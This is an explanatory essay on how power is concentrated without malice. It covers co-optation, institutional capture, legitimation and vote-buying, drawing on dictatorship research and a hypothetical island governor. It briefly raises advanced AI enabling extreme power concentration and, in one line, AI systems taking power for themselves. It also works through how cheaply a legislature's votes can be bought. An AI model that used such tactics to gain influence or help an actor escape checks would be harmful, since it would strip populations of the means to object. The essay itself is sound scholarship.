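# How power can be concentrated by co-optation and persuasion, without intent to harm

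## What does it mean to concentrate power without malice?

Power becomes concentrated when fewer people make more of the decisions and everyone else loses the means to object. Coups and conquests do this quickly, but a ruler can also concentrate power by paying or promoting the people who could resist, by drawing watchdog institutions into the ruler's own organisation, and by persuading or distracting the rest of the population. None of these three methods requires a wish to hurt anyone. Political scientists have studied them mainly in dictatorships, and sociologists mainly in ordinary public agencies. Some researchers now worry that advanced AI would make them far more effective.

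In a hypothetical island province, the governor is deservedly popular and spends the harbour revenue on clinics and school meals. When a newspaper columnist attacks her housing policy, she hires him to fix it at three times his old salary. The provincial audit office has had a leaking roof for years, so she gives it a new building and a generous grant, which she renews each spring. Her one serious rival becomes director of the port. At the third election, nobody runs against her. She has jailed no one, and most islanders live better than before. But if she decided to close the clinic in the north, no one on the island would have the platform, the money or the office to stop her.

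The governor's power is easy to underrate because she so rarely has to overcome anybody. Adapting a formula from the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". Since this definition includes overcoming resistance but doesn't require it, it covers the governor's case, where resistance never forms. The people who could have organised it belong to the island's elites, meaning people whose position lets them block or remove a ruler, such as officers, legislators, judges, owners and party leaders. Famous or wealthy people count as elites in this sense only if they have that ability.

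She co-opted the columnist and the rival. Co-optation means bringing actual or potential opponents into one's own structure, through office, money or status, so that they stop being a threat. The sociologist Philip Selznick set out the idea in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of a federal development agency in the Tennessee Valley. A dictionary entry on *co-optation* credits him with the term and paraphrases him as saying that an organisation manages opposition by giving outsiders formal or informal power, because of their elite standing, their expertise or their ability to threaten its essential commitments. So the outsiders get something, sometimes a lot. Loterre's *cooptation*, an entry in an online scientific vocabulary, distinguishes a symbolic version, which has no significant effect on what the organisation does, from one that ends in "goal displacement", where the organisation's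 resources go to purposes other than the original ones. The columnist may really change the housing policy, but he has still stopped writing the column.

Capture is the corresponding condition for an institution. A captured institution still operates but serves the actor it exists to check. For example, an audit office is captured if it publishes a report every year but never reports anything that embarrasses the governor.

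Propaganda here means communication designed to produce support or passivity, whether or not it is true or its author is sincere. The word usually implies lying, but this wider sense includes a governor's photographs of a clinic opening, even though the clinic exists and she is proud of it.

Finally, the islanders live under domination, which means that another person has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if she never uses it. Domination describes people's position relative to a ruler, so they can be dominated even when services such as school meals are excellent.

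### Benefactors, opportunists and rescuers

An actor is non-malicious if harming the population is not one of their goals. This definition is broad enough to include very different people.

A sincere benefactor wants the population to flourish and believes that her own rule is the best way to achieve this. A self-interested actor wants office, wealth or a place in the history books, and does not care what happens to everyone else unless it gets in the way. A third kind of actor takes control to avert a danger, perhaps without enjoying it. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar imagines someone who took power reluctantly because others were racing to build unsafe AI and concentrated power seemed the lesser evil. She lists this among the reasons a future under concentrated power might still turn out all right, but does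 not find those reasons particularly compelling.

These actors are likely to go wrong in different ways. A benefactor tends to see checks as obstacles to the good she is doing. An opportunist treats people well while he needs their work, their taxes or their votes, and has no reason to continue once he doesn't. A rescuer's claim to power ends in principle when the danger passes, but he is usually the one who judges whether it has. Hadshar's version of "power corrupts" applies to all of them. She argues that once their position is secure, rulers who began with good intentions have no incentive to keep serving most people's interests and face no repercussions for backtracking when those interests become inconvenient.

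It is hard to tell these actors apart from the outside, and in the early years it may be no easier to tell any of them from a malicious actor. The grant to the audit office looks the same in the budget whether the governor values good accounting or wants a grateful auditor. Every ruler has reason to claim good intentions, and people on the payroll have reason to agree. The governor may not know her own motives, since she could believe that her rival is a good port director and also feel safer now that he has the job. Intentions can also change over a career, and the people within a company or ministry want different things. In a fictional scenario in Hadshar's profile, a government centralises AI development because it fears a foreign competitor, and company executives then use the same fear to protect a merger. That arrangement would be hard to attribute to a single motive.

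In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar noted that power-seeking may go together with traits such as lack of empathy and sadism, so the people who win a struggle for power may have worse character than average. This is a reason to discount professions of goodwill somewhat, especially from those who fought hardest for the job, though it doesn't show that the professions are false. It is usually more useful to ask what the actor can now do and what anyone else can do about it, because both leave evidence.

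### Legitimation, repression and co-optation

Research on dictatorships offers the best-developed account of how rulers hold on to power. A review of the field by Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) notes that no dictator is inherently secure in office, since threats can come from the regime's own elites, from opposition groups and from elsewhere in society. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, similarly argued that an autocracy can break down because ordinary citizens rebel, opponents organise resistance, or strategically important members of the elite split off. In his framework, a lasting regime counters these threats by persuading citizens that its rule is legitimate, repressing opponents and co-opting elites.

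Legitimation means getting people to accept a ruler's right to rule. Gerschewski takes the idea from Weber and uses it without implying approval. It depends on whether people believe in the ruler's right, and the result can range from active consent to mere toleration. Following the political scientist David Easton, he divides the support it produces into two kinds. People give specific support in return for goods such as growth, public order and social security. Diffuse support is for what the regime is or stands for, and it can come from ideology, religion, nationalism, a leader's charisma or a foreign threat. The governor relies mostly on specific support, so she has to keep delivering those goods.

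Repression means deterring or disabling opponents by force, punishment or the threat of either. Gerschewski distinguishes two kinds. High-intensity repression is visible and targets well-known leaders, large crowds or major organisations, while low-intensity repression includes surveillance, petty intimidation and the denial of jobs or education.

In his account, co-optation is the capacity to tie strategically relevant actors to the regime, so that they do not obstruct it and instead use their resources to support it. He borrows two terms from Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support a ruler needs to stay in office, and the selectorate is everyone who could in principle be chosen for that coalition. Co-optation binds members of the selectorate to the winning coalition. Its formal channels are parties, parliaments and elections, which look democratic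 and which scholars once dismissed as cosmetic. Its informal channels are patronage, clientelism and corruption.

Power gained without malice rests mainly on co-optation and legitimation. It also involves co-opting more people than in Gerschewski's scheme, where rulers co-opt insiders, chiefly military and business elites, and repress organised opponents. The governor co-opted her opponents as well, so she had much less opposition left to repress.

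Gerschewski's *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, which tests its theory on forty-five East Asian regimes, contrasts an over-politicising logic with a de-politicising one. Over-politicising regimes mobilise the population against an enemy. De-politicising regimes keep public questions from being contested, satisfy people with material well-being and internal security, and turn them into passive followers. Gerschewski is sympathetic to the idea that democracies face the same tasks towards people, opposition and elite, but says that this would need more systematic theory and perhaps different concepts, such as "compulsion" or "coercion" instead of repression. Applying the framework to an elected government or a company therefore extends it beyond autocracies.

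All of this takes money and effort, and whatever a regime spends on one pillar is unavailable for the others. Repressing popular discontent also risks the regime's legitimacy, and favouring one part of the elite alienates another. Control also makes it harder for the regime to learn what people think. Gerschewski found a 1967 memo in which an East German diplomat described a North Korean polling booth with an unsharpened pencil in it. When an older woman asked what to do with her ballot paper, officials made her drop it into the box unmarked, so the regime got its vote without learning her opinion.

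### Force in reserve

The governor's island is simpler than most real cases, which combine rewards with threats. Gerschewski calls repression one of the backbones of autocracy, though he argues that it is too costly to sustain a regime alone. In his example, Burma's military junta gave each officer a separate domain, profitable enough to keep him loyal but confined enough to keep him from growing too strong. It also collected incriminating evidence on the same officers in case it needed to discipline them.

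Co-optation and repression support each other. Co-optation leaves fewer people who might lead an opposition, and repression makes it riskier for those who remain to mobilise. A ruler who co-opts well therefore seldom has to use force, so the rarity of force is weak evidence that nobody is afraid.

The border between co-optation and repression is also blurred. Gerschewski adopts a definition of repression that refers to physical sanctions, but his category of low-intensity repression includes refusing someone a job. If every good job on the island comes from the governor, her power to hire is also a power to punish, whether or not she has thought of it that way.

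### Telling co-optation from compromise

Politics consists largely of deals, and not every deal is a step towards domination. A workable test is whether the party that was won over can still oppose the other and bear the consequences.

Suppose the island's dockworkers threaten to strike and the governor offers them a ten per cent rise. The union accepts and promises two years without stoppages. This is a compromise, because the union keeps its members, strike fund and elected officers, and can still strike if the governor breaks her word. The head of the audit office also did well out of her deal with the governor. But the grant comes up for renewal every spring at the governor's discretion, and a damaging report in February could lead to forty people losing their jobs in April. Nobody has asked the auditor to soften anything, and she is still free to publish, but the deal has co-opted her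 because a damaging report would put those jobs at risk.

What the recipient keeps decides the matter, not the size of the payment. Canonical models of political transition, which Paine summarises in a separate paper on power sharing, give a reason. They assume that an autocrat has a commitment problem. The opposition can mobilise a violent threat only occasionally, and the ruler would prefer to buy it off with temporary concessions, such as higher public-sector wages or subsidies, while leaving political institutions as they are. When the threat fades, the ruler can withdraw the concessions. Reformed institutions may give the opposition something the ruler cannot take back so easily. Paine's examples of power sharing include appointed cabinet posts and regional autonomy, which would often differ in how much the recipient keeps. A ruler can dismiss a minister by signing a letter, while an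 autonomous region has its own officials and revenue.

The test has limits. Whether a loss is bearable is a matter of degree, and the same dismissal ruins one auditor and merely annoys another who has family money. Dependence can also build up over years without any single deal to examine. When critics join a government because it has persuaded them, we should ask whether they could leave and resume their old work. The most serious gap is that the test covers only the parties to the bargain. If the governor, the port director and the dockworkers' union divided the harbour revenue among themselves, each could remain able to oppose the others while the rest of the island had no say.

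### When concentration becomes extreme

Hadshar uses "extreme power concentration" to mean that a very small number of people make all the important decisions about the future, with no effective oversight. She limits the term to humans and treats AI systems that take power for themselves as a separate problem, though she grants that many scenarios would involve both. The threshold is very high. By her figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns even one per cent of it. Seizing a single government would not be enough, because no institution today makes all the important decisions. She thinks advanced AI could make such concentration possible, chiefly by letting small groups do without other people's labour and cooperation.

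The definition does not depend on motive or on whether people are miserable. A benevolent dictator whose subjects were all rich would satisfy it. So might a country that still held elections. In the interview, Hadshar describes voters who choose whichever candidate promises the best handouts and are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what people read.

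Stead and Hobbs use a stricter definition, which requires that AI enable one actor or a small group to severely disempower a majority of people, and that the result become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The second requirement is lock-in, meaning that a distribution of power or a set of values can no longer realistically be changed. Hadshar considers permanence a likely consequence of extreme concentration and a large part of its danger, but does not include it in the definition. A ruler who made every important decision in the world, but whose system would fall apart at her death, would meet Hadshar's definition but not Stead and Hobbs's.

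## How are powerful opponents bought off?

The governor could not afford to triple every islander's salary, but most islanders have no means of removing her, so she can reserve large payments for the few who do. Formal models suggest that even these few may sell their support for much less than the power they give up is worth, because each may be easy to replace, control only one vote among many, or expect a potential ally to sell first.

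### Supporters and their substitutes

*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2005) uses two numbers to explain how rulers spend money, the size of the winning coalition (W) and the size of the selectorate from which its members come (S). In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine W. In an autocracy, the winning coalition may be a handful of powerful people, and the selectorate may be the officers or party members with enough rank to hope to join them. This theory, known as selectorate theory, assumes that rulers want to stay in office. The assumption also covers rulers who want to do good, since they need to be in office to carry out projects such as building clinics.

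The number of supporters a ruler needs (W) affects what kind of reward she hands out. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a leader with $1,000 to spend. She can buy a public good worth $20 to each person in society, or divide the money among her supporters. If she needs ten supporters, each can get $100 and will prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, each would get only $10 and would prefer the public good. At fifty, each would get $20, so the two options are worth the same to them.

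Real policies mix the two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Bates on African governments that bought farmers' crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and then offered subsidised seed, fertiliser, loans and irrigation. A higher crop price would have helped every farmer, but subsidies let the government choose which farmers to help.

How much a ruler must pay supporters depends on the ratio W/S. A challenger who asks one of the ruler's supporters to change sides can offer a great deal now, because he needs the help. But once he is established, he will rebuild his coalition from the people he likes best, and nobody knows in advance who they are. In the model, this liking is called "affinity" and can be anything from friendship to shared ideology. If every ordering of his preferences is equally likely, a defector's chance of a lasting place in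 the coalition is W/S. When W is small and S is large, a defector will probably get nothing after the first payment.

A simplified version of the model in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, puts a monetary value on that fear. It leaves out public goods, taxation and revolution, so the ruler's only expense is private payments. Revenue is the same every year, all supporters receive equal pay and value each extra unit of money equally, and the ruler loses power if any of them defects. A challenger can spend a full year's revenue on his coalition at the start but cannot commit to anything after that.

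Suppose the island's revenue is 100 million a year, and the governor needs ten supporters out of a selectorate of one hundred. The challenger offers 10 million to each of the ten people he needs. After that, a defector has a one-in-ten chance of staying on at the normal rate of pay. The discount factor, d, is the fraction of a payment's value that it keeps today if it is due next year. At d = 0.9, a million due next year is worth 900,000 now.

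If the governor pays each supporter about 1.1 million every year, those payments are worth about 11 million today. A supporter who defects gets 10 million immediately plus a one-in-ten chance of the later payments, worth about 1 million. The two options are equal, so about 1.1 million a year is the least she can pay to keep each supporter loyal. She pays about 11 million a year in total and keeps the other 89 million.

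For the general formula, let R be yearly revenue and z each supporter's yearly pay. Staying is worth z/(1 − d). Defecting is worth R/W now, plus a W/S chance of receiving z every year from next year on, which comes to (W/S) × z × d/(1 − d). Setting the two equal and solving for the governor's total bill, W × z, as a share of revenue gives

(1 − d) / (1 − d × W/S).

At d = 0.9, this share is 11% when W/S is 0.1 and 18% when it is 0.5. When W/S is 1, it is 100%, because a defector is then certain to keep his place under a new ruler. Most of the saving comes from the first few substitutes. The governor must spend all 100 million on her ten supporters if they are the only eligible people, but only 55 million if one more islander becomes eligible.

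A ruler therefore gains from having many people who could fill a few important posts. The governor might start a training scheme for young administrators because the island needs them, but the scheme would also make her current officials more anxious to keep their jobs. She could use the money this saves to fund school meals. In the model, whatever is left after paying supporters is the leader's to spend as she likes, even if she chooses to spend it on others.

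The result depends on how patient supporters are. If they value next year's money at half of this year's, the governor's bill at W/S = 0.1 rises from 11% of revenue to 53%. Supporters who expect her to lose power soon would behave similarly, since they would count on fewer future payments.

There is some dispute about how well the theory fits the evidence. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that democratic leaders last on average only about half as long in office as autocrats, as one would expect if large coalitions are expensive to keep. But autocracies and democracies differ in many other ways. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, object that the statistical method behind the theory's main tests leaves out relevant variables and so biases the results. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors replied in the same journal with a retest. They disagree over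 whether coalition size accounts for most of democracy's effects. The arithmetic above holds either way, but the answer affects how well it describes real governments.

### Votes that cost almost nothing

Some opponents sit on a body that decides by vote, such as a legislature, a court or a board. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that such a body can cost far less to corrupt than a single official, even though there are more people to pay, if the buyer can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

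Suppose the island has a nine-member assembly, and the governor proposes a measure that would give her sole control of the harbour budget. Each member dislikes the measure as much as personally losing 100,000. It needs five votes to pass, and without an offer all nine would vote no. The governor offers each member 10 for a yes vote, or 100,010 if that vote is decisive, meaning that exactly four of the other eight also vote yes.

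| Yes votes among the other eight | Result for a member who votes no | Result for a member who votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3: the measure fails either way | 0 | +10 |
| 4: this member decides | 0 | +10 (loses 100,000, receives 100,010) |
| 5 to 8: the measure passes either way | −100,000 | −99,990 |

Each member is 10 better off voting yes, whatever he expects the others to do, so all nine vote yes. The measure passes with four votes to spare, so no single vote is decisive. The governor owes the members 90 in total, and the decision costs them 900,000.

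A single official with the same feelings would have demanded at least 100,000. The assembly is cheaper because no member can stop the measure alone, so each is selling a vote that won't change the outcome. Dal Bó works through a committee of three in his 2004 draft and finds that the result holds for committees of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity every yes vote is decisive, so the governor would have to pay every member in full. She can also avoid a suspicious-looking landslide by making the offer to only six members, in which case the measure passes six to three and costs her 60.

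Promising one another beforehand to vote no doesn't help the members, because each would still gain 10 by breaking the promise, whether or not the others kept theirs.

A secret ballot does help, because the governor can no longer tell whose vote was decisive. She can only offer payments that depend on the measure passing, and to be sure of winning she must offer five members slightly more than 100,000 each. This raises the price from 90 to just over 500,000. She may still gain by paying it. If the measure is worth 600,000 to her, it would pass even though it costs the members 900,000 in total.

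The scheme also fails if nobody believes the large promise. If exactly five members voted yes, each of those votes would be decisive and the governor would owe 500,050. A member who doubts that she would pay has good reason to vote no when his vote might matter. But only severe doubt would make the scheme fail. In a longer version of the paper, first issued in 2000, Dal Bó considers a committee of three whose members know all the offers and ignore any promises that add up to more than the buyer stands to gain. If she stands to gain enough to compensate two members, a majority, she can arrange her offers so that she pays almost nothing. It therefore helps her to look rich and eager, which an ordinary buyer would try to hide.

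Members can protect themselves with binding agreements. They might contract in advance that anyone who votes yes must compensate those who vote no, and Dal Bó suggests that disciplined political parties do something similar. Alternatively, the assembly could hold a secret vote on whether to require unanimity before it considers the measure. The governor could then no longer pass the measure for almost nothing, though the new price depends on how easy it is to switch to unanimity. If all nine members must agree to the switch, the governor can pay one of them a little over 100,000 to block it, and the measure then passes at no further cost. If any one member can force the switch, the governor has to compensate everyone, but each member then has a veto and the assembly would struggle to pass anything.

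The price also rises when members care how they themselves vote, whatever the outcome. A yes vote might trouble a member's conscience or lose him support at the next election. If it would take 20,000 to make up for this, the governor must pay slightly more than that for each vote she buys, so six votes cost a little over 120,000. This is a reason for legislators to vote in public, where constituents can punish them. But public voting also lets the governor see how each member voted, and Dal Bó concludes that secrecy is better unless the pressure from constituents is both strong and well informed. An executive can also get around that pressure by promising a project to the constituents themselves. A member who secures a new school for his district may lose no support for backing the harbour measure.

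The governor may not know exactly how much each member dislikes the measure. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) study a buyer in this position, who has to allow for the chance that any one vote will be decisive. An earlier working paper, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, explains why such a buyer may pay more people than she needs. The more votes she appears to have bought, the less likely any one vote is to be decisive, and the less each member asks for it. The paper gives the real example of Jimmy Hoffa, an American union leader who bribed jurors. According to a witness, Partin, Hoffa tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. His bribes were visible, small compared with what was at stake, and went to more people than he needed.

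Broader evidence also suggests that influence is cheap. Dal Bó cites American data in which interest groups received political benefits worth roughly 10,000 times what they spent. This is consistent with his model, but there are other possible explanations. For instance, the benefits might have come for reasons unrelated to the spending. The ratio also doesn't show whether anyone made offers tied to decisive votes. The next section covers recorded bribe prices from Peru, which show in more detail what a ruler paid different kinds of people.

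### Rewarding whoever stays out

The governor's most dangerous opponents may be groups outside her circle that could remove her only by acting together. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) argues that rulers who enrich themselves at almost everyone's expense can survive in countries with weak institutions by keeping such groups from acting together. Whenever one group calls for an uprising, the ruler can tax that group and give the proceeds to the group whose help the uprising needs.

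Imagine a greedier ruler on a neighbouring island, where fishermen and farmers each earn 100 million a year. She takes 10 million a year from each group for herself. Either group can propose removing her, but she falls only if the other agrees. If the farmers join the fishermen, the farmers save 10 million every year from now on. With d at 0.9, as before, that is worth 100 million today.

If the fishermen proposed removing the ruler, she would make the farmers a better offer by cancelling their tax this year and giving them 95 million taken from the fishermen. This would be worth 105 million to the farmers, so they would refuse to join, even though she would tax them again next year. The fishermen foresee this and never make the proposal. The farmers don't propose it either, because they expect the ruler would buy off the fishermen in the same way. Both groups go on paying 10 million a year,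 and the ruler never has to pay the reward.

An observer would see two groups paying their taxes and no sign of a threat. This method is close to repression, because the reward comes from money taken as a punishment. Even so, a ruler who wishes nobody harm could use it. If she sincerely believed that her removal would ruin the island, she could make the same threat and feel lucky that she never had to carry it out.

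The ruler can take only so much from the farmers and still buy them off. At a tax of 40 million, lasting freedom from it would be worth 400 million to them. She could offer at most 140 million, by cancelling their tax and giving them everything the fishermen earn. The other 260 million would have to come from elsewhere, such as a mine or a foreign donor. Patient opponents cost more to buy off because they value future years of freedom from the ruler more highly. In selectorate theory, patience has the opposite effect, because patient supporters accept less now for fear of losing years of future pay.

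Income from mines and donors also affects how rulers respond to unrest. In cross-national tests by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, governments facing revolutionary pressure tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian if they had income that needed little work from citizens, such as resource rents or foreign aid. Governments without such income tended to provide more public goods and to democratise. These public goods include free speech and freedom of assembly, which make citizens more productive and so raise tax revenue, but also make it easier to organise against the government. A ruler with oil income can restrict these freedoms and do without the extra tax revenue. Advanced AI could create another source of income that needs few workers.

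### What a parliamentary seat is worth

Many payments to powerful people take the form of an office, whose value is hard to measure. In *The Returns to Office in a “Rubber Stamp” Parliament*, the political scientist Rory Truex (2014) estimated the value of one such office, a seat in China's National People's Congress. The Congress has a reputation for approving whatever the leadership puts before it, yet Truex found that more than 500 of its deputies were chief executives of companies.

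A simple comparison between their companies and others would be misleading, because the leadership may choose the heads of firms that are already doing well. Truex therefore used entropy balancing, which weights some comparison firms more heavily than others so that the group's relevant financial characteristics match those of the firms whose heads hold seats. He matched the two groups as they stood before the 2008–2012 Congress and then compared their performance over its term. His model also used fixed effects to remove constant differences between firms.

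He estimated that a seat added 1.5 percentage points to a firm's yearly returns and 3 to 4 percentage points to its operating profit margin. For a firm with sales of 1 billion yuan, the higher margin would mean 30 to 40 million yuan of extra operating profit each year.

The study is observational because seats were not assigned at random. Although it matched firms on past finances, officials may have chosen executives whose firms were about to improve for reasons absent from the accounts, such as a promising new product or a well-placed friend. The estimate also measures only what the seat was worth to the firm, not whether the executive became more loyal or would ever have opposed the party.

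Truex attributes the gain mainly to a "reputation boost", and not necessarily to influence over policy. If he is right, the state gives up little of its own money or power when it grants a seat, because the extra profit comes largely from how other people treat the company. The governor might do the same by offering seats on an advisory council that has prestige but little power.

### Conviction, status and trust

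In these models, a large enough payment can win anyone's support, which describes some opponents poorly. Selectorate theory allows for affinity between leaders and supporters, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues solve their model for cases where it is very small, because strong affinities would let a leader keep her natural supporters whatever she paid them. A ruler doesn't need to pay people who believe in her, but an opponent who thinks her rule is wrong may refuse any sum, or take the money and go on opposing her.

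Even a few people who refuse every offer can make everyone else more expensive to buy off. Suppose three of the nine assembly members would never accept an offer, and the rules require six votes to pass a measure. The governor then needs all six of the others, so each of their votes is decisive, and her total cost rises from 60 to just over 600,000. Dal Bó makes the general point that a committee with some incorruptible members can protect itself with a supermajority rule, without requiring unanimity.

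Status is difficult to buy because it depends on what other people think. The governor can appoint a critic to her advisory council, but she can't order the islanders to admire him for it. If they come to see the council as a home for people who have sold out, a seat will lower a member's reputation. Appointing too many people has the same effect more slowly. An opposition leader whose followers respect him for refusing offers also risks losing that respect if he accepts one, and a higher salary may not make up for it.

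Finally, money works badly when people don't trust the ruler to keep paying. The columnist is valuable to the governor because he has readers. Two years after he stops writing, most of them will have found someone else to read, and she could cut his salary with little risk. This is the ruler's commitment problem as the opponent sees it, and it strongly affects how long such deals last. A careful columnist would ask for more of the money in advance, or for a contract that a court would enforce against the governor. If she has already won over the judges, she can't credibly offer him that contract, so he will want the money in advance.

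## How are institutions and organised opponents absorbed?

A ruler who buys off individual opponents has to keep doing it. If she hires a critical columnist, his editor can give the column to someone else, and the next head of the audit office may be braver than the last. She can avoid this by absorbing the whole organisation. She usually keeps it running, because a court or parliament that still meets makes her rule look lawful and gives people somewhere to take their complaints. To control it, she only has to change who appoints its members, who pays them, or what they lose by doing their job properly. If the organisation is strong, though, it may also change her policies, as happened to a public agency in the American South in the 1930s.

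### Sharing the work and sharing the power

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop a poor river basin across seven states. The agency built dams for flood control, shipping and electricity, made fertiliser, and tried to improve farming. Its leaders didn't want to impose programmes from Washington, so they promised "grass-roots" administration, which meant working through existing institutions in the Valley. They also needed to avoid opposition from the region's farm leaders, because private power companies were already fighting the agency's sale of public electricity.

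Selznick did the fieldwork for *TVA and the Grass Roots* in the early 1940s. In his account, the TVA's most important partners were the land-grant colleges, state institutions that taught agriculture with federal support. Their extension services employed county agents, who advised farmers in person. The TVA handed much of its farm programme to these colleges, and county agents helped to choose and supervise the farms that tested its fertiliser. Harcourt Morgan, one of the agency's three directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee and shared the colleges' outlook. The agency's agricultural staff also shared it and came to represent the colleges inside the TVA. The extension services were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence.

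Selznick calls this arrangement informal co-optation. An organisation under pressure from a group with real power gives that group a say in policy, usually without announcing it, because an open admission would weaken its claim to serve everybody. (Gerschewski uses "informal" differently, to mean patronage and corruption.) Formal co-optation is public and, in Selznick's terms, shares the burdens of power rather than power itself. For example, the TVA encouraged farmers to form county associations, which bought and handled fertiliser and helped to run the demonstrations. Their members took on work and responsibility and made the programme look local, but the agency and the colleges kept control of the important decisions.

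The colleges used their share of power over the TVA to influence its policies. The TVA first planned to buy wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public conservation and recreation. Its agricultural staff objected to taking farmland out of private ownership, and the agency cut its purchases to little more than the land the reservoirs needed. It also helped the colleges keep a rival federal body, the Soil Conservation Service, out of the Valley, and sided with them against the Farm Security Administration, which existed to help poor farmers and tenants. The fertiliser programme mainly reached farmers who owned their land and could afford to experiment. The agency ran it through the white colleges and largely bypassed the Black ones.

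In return, farm leaders defended the TVA in Congress, and its electricity programme survived. Much of the harm from this bargain fell on tenants and Black farmers, who had no part in making it. Someone who cared mostly about cheap power might still think it a good one.

Selznick's distinction between formal and informal co-optation helps to show when co-optation concentrates power. A ruler who formally co-opts a weak group gains helpers and gives up almost nothing. If she informally co-opts a strong group, she keeps her position but has to share control over how she uses it. The TVA's directors were public-spirited by most accounts, but the agency still gradually came to favour the interests of its strongest partners, through many small decisions about land, staff and fertiliser that didn't require anyone to wish the tenants harm.

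A single case can't show how the agency would have fared without the colleges. Not everyone accepts Selznick's reading, either. *Power Plays*, a later history, treats the same events as a series of conflicts and gives a large role to New Deal infighting and "ruthless domination". On that account, the TVA's course depended more on who won these conflicts than on quiet accommodation.

### Recognition without gains

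William Gamson, another sociologist, studied how often American protest groups became part of the system they had challenged. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he drew a random sample of 53 groups active between 1800 and 1945, including trade unions, reform societies and revolutionary parties. He sorted their outcomes into four types, based on whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of its constituency and whether the people it spoke for gained any new advantages.

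| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accept the group | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| Opponents don't accept the group | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Gamson uses "co-optation" more narrowly than Selznick, to mean recognition without gains. The governor would co-opt the dockworkers' union in this sense by giving it a seat on a harbour committee that never raised pay. She would pre-empt it by raising pay while refusing to meet the union. Pre-emption would leave the dockworkers better off, but their union might decline for lack of a cause, and then nobody could organise a strike if she reversed the rise.

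Only eleven of the 53 groups, about one in five, won recognition without real gains or real gains without recognition. This probably understates how often groups were absorbed, because a group that won both may also have become too comfortable to oppose anyone again, and Gamson's two questions don't measure that. The groups also operated in a country with elections and courts, so the proportions may be quite different under a dictatorship.

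Groups that aimed to displace their opponents fared much worse than the rest. Of the 53 groups, 16 had this aim, and only two of them gained acceptance and one gained new advantages. Among the other 37, 23 gained acceptance and 25 gained new advantages. The 16 may have been weak for other reasons, but the gap makes sense, since an opponent can grant higher wages or a say in decisions and keep its own position. It has much less to offer a group that wants that position.

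### Seats for the opposition

Most dictators keep a parliament, often with opposition parties in it. *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats* (Gandhi and Przeworski, 2007) argues that a ruler can hand out money and privileges directly, but needs a forum to bargain over policy. In a parliament, the ruler controls who gets in, groups can state demands without seeming to rebel, and both sides can compromise out of public view and then turn the result into law.

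Groups that accept seats or influence from a regime can pursue some of their aims legally, and they then have something to lose if the regime falls. King Hussein of Jordan, for instance, gave the Muslim Brotherhood influence over education and social policy in exchange for its cooperation. In Poland, the Communist leader Edward Gierek planned to fill a quarter of parliament with Catholic deputies, later saying that he wanted "to broaden the political base of the authorities".

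The ruler also takes a risk, because the institutions may defy the ruler's wishes. Brazil's generals set up one party to support them and another to serve as the official opposition. In 1967 and 1968 these parties rejected a government tax bill and refused to lift the immunity of a deputy who had insulted the armed forces. Such defeats are unusual. More than 96 per cent of autocrats' initiatives pass, according to a figure cited by Gandhi and Przeworski, though it leaves out concessions the ruler makes before a bill reaches the floor.

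Gandhi and Przeworski tested whether parliaments keep rulers in office, using data on autocrats in 139 countries from 1946 to 1996. They predicted whether each ruler should have needed no parties, one party or several parties in the legislature. They based this on rough indicators of how much he needed people's cooperation and how strong his opposition was, such as whether the country relied on mineral exports and whether he had inherited existing parties. Rulers who allowed at least as many parties as predicted lasted 8.38 years on average, and those who allowed fewer lasted 3.30.

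The gap is large, but some of it may reflect reverse causation. A general who loses power in his second year may not yet have held elections, so his short tenure would explain why he had no parliament. *Authoritarian institutions and regime survival*, which covers 108 countries, also finds that legislatures make dictators more stable but that parties can make them less so. It argues that a party can protect the old elite's interests under a new democracy, which gives members of that elite less reason to fear or resist democracy.

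*Legislative Cooptation in Authoritarian Regimes* (Tavana and York, 2025) uses 150,000 individual votes from the whole history of Kuwait's National Assembly to examine what rulers get for their concessions. Because the government takes part in the assembly, the study could measure how far members cooperated with it. Both economic favours and policy concessions made members more cooperative. The difference matters to the public, because a member who votes with the government in return for a contract, rather than for a law his constituents wanted, is no longer using his vote to represent them.

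### The Russian bargain

Russians call parties that accept this kind of deal the "systemic" opposition. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), an American think tank, the terms were that the Communists and two smaller parties would support important legislation, tone down their rhetoric, avoid sensitive subjects and withdraw candidates the authorities disliked. In exchange, each would get a more or less guaranteed share of the vote, places on its candidate lists for its financial backers and, in recent years, one governorship.

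The political scientists Ora John Reuter and Graeme Robertson (2015) examined whether such deals reduce protest by comparing who held leadership posts in Russia's 83 regional legislatures with two datasets on opposition protest. They argue that a post such as a committee chair brings its holder money and influence, and that in return the holder does not mobilise supporters to protest. Consistent with this, the opposition protested less where it held such posts. However, the authorities decide who gets the posts, and they may favour local opposition branches that already protested little. Reuter and Robertson conclude only that co-optation in legislatures "may" prolong authoritarian rule by reducing protest.

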